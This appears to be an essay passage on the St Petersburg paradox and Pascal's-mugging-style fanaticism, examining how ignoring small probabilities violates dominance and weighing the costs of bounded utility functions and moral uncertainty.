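*The St. Petersburg Paradox*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls it absurd that a rational person should pay millions to play the St. Petersburg game. A player has a 3/4 chance of winning at most $4. The huge prizes come from very long, improbable runs of tosses, so she could disregard them by treating sufficiently improbable outcomes as impossible.

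An agent who ignores small probabilities can violate dominance even for finite mixtures, depending on what she ignores. Suppose she disregards every outcome with a probability below one in 1,000. A machine draws one of 10,000 numbered balls and gives her an extra year of life plus as many minutes as the number on the ball. Each outcome has a probability of one in 10,000, so she ignores them all and sees no value in using the machine. She would rather have one extra day for certain, which violates dominance because every result the machine can give is better than the day.

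She could instead ignore the most extreme outcomes as a group, up to a total probability of one in 1,000. The machine then keeps nearly all its value. In the St Petersburg game, she ignores all outcomes after toss 10, which have a total probability of 1/1,024, and values the game at 10 years.

This version violates dominance as well. Suppose a treatment takes one day of her life and has a 1 in 800 chance of adding a century. That chance is worth about 46 days, so she accepts. Now someone offers to toss a coin and give her the treatment only if it lands heads. Her chance of the century is now 1 in 1,600, which she ignores, so she counts only the even chance of losing a day. She refuses, although heads gives her a treatment she would accept and tails leaves her no worse off.

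Ignoring risks one at a time is also dangerous. A person who disregards a 1 in 2,000 risk of death every day has a 63 percent chance of dying from it within 2,000 days. She can avoid this by considering all the days together, but then her choices depend on how she groups them. Tarsney's theory avoids some of these problems because its threshold applies to sets of outcomes and varies with the stakes and the background.

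### Putting a limit on utility

With bounded utility, every lottery has a finite expected utility under any prior, and dominance holds for countable mixtures. Suppose n extra years have a utility of 1 − 1/2^(n/100). The first hundred years then take her halfway to the limit of 1, the next hundred take her halfway again, and so on:

| Extra years | Utility |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 0.75 |
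| 1,000 | 0.9990 |
| 1,000,000 | almost exactly 1 |

The St Petersburg game now has a utility of about 0.05, the same as seven and a half years for certain. She still prefers a longer life to a shorter one, however long both are. As Tarsney explains, the standard axioms don't require someone who values each life equally to maximise the expected number of lives saved. Their utility can be any increasing function of the number saved, including one that levels off.

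But near the limit, she is almost indifferent to enormous gains. Going from 1,000 extra years to a million adds about 0.001 to her utility, the same as her first seven weeks. She would also refuse to swap a guaranteed 1,000 years for a 99.9 percent chance of a trillion years.

A higher limit would make these choices less strange, but it would also let the mugger promise more utility. If the limit were 10⁵⁰ times the value of one ordinary life, a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance of nearly reaching it would still be worth about 10¹⁰ lives. A limit guarantees that expected utilities are finite, but it stops tiny chances from dominating decisions only if it is fairly low. The axioms don't determine how high the limit should be.

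If physics allows only finitely many histories, some outcome is best and utility is bounded. But an agent that isn't certain of this must still decide how much to value the larger worlds that other physical theories allow. For the agents that Wyeth and Hutter describe, continuity already bounds utility.

Uncertainty about morality can also bring the problem back. In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) discusses the proposal to treat moral theories like other hypotheses and choose the act with the highest expected value across them. He points out that this leads to fanaticism, in which improbable but enormous stakes dominate the decision. So someone who is 99 percent confident that value has a limit might still have to act on the 1 percent chance that it doesn't, unless she also limits how much each theory can count.

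Wilkinson recognizes that his argument about the future could support attitudes to risk that make expectations finite, including those represented by suitable non-linear utility functions. He looks for another solution because he wants to know whether risk-neutral people can keep their view.

The most direct objection to bounding utility is that it misstates what some people want. In reply to McGee's argument from sure losses, Yudkowsky wrote that "the utility function is not up for grabs". He loves life without limit, and he thinks a theory of choice should serve that preference, not be a reason to replace it with one that is easier to calculate. Christiano partly agrees. He thinks bounded utility is by far the easiest way out, but unbounded utility is an assumption about preferences, so it isn't clear that we are free to reject it. He suggests that people who really have such preferences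 may have to stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty and find another way to describe what they want under uncertainty.

Another reader of Christiano's post replies that people can easily say "I have unbounded utility" without connecting it to how they make decisions. Wanting every additional year is compatible with bounded utility. Unbounded utility also requires accepting reckless gambles, such as giving up a certain thousand years for a one-in-a-trillion chance of some much longer life. Someone who would refuse every such gamble has bounded utility if she satisfies the axioms. For someone who would accept, bounding her utility would change what she wants.
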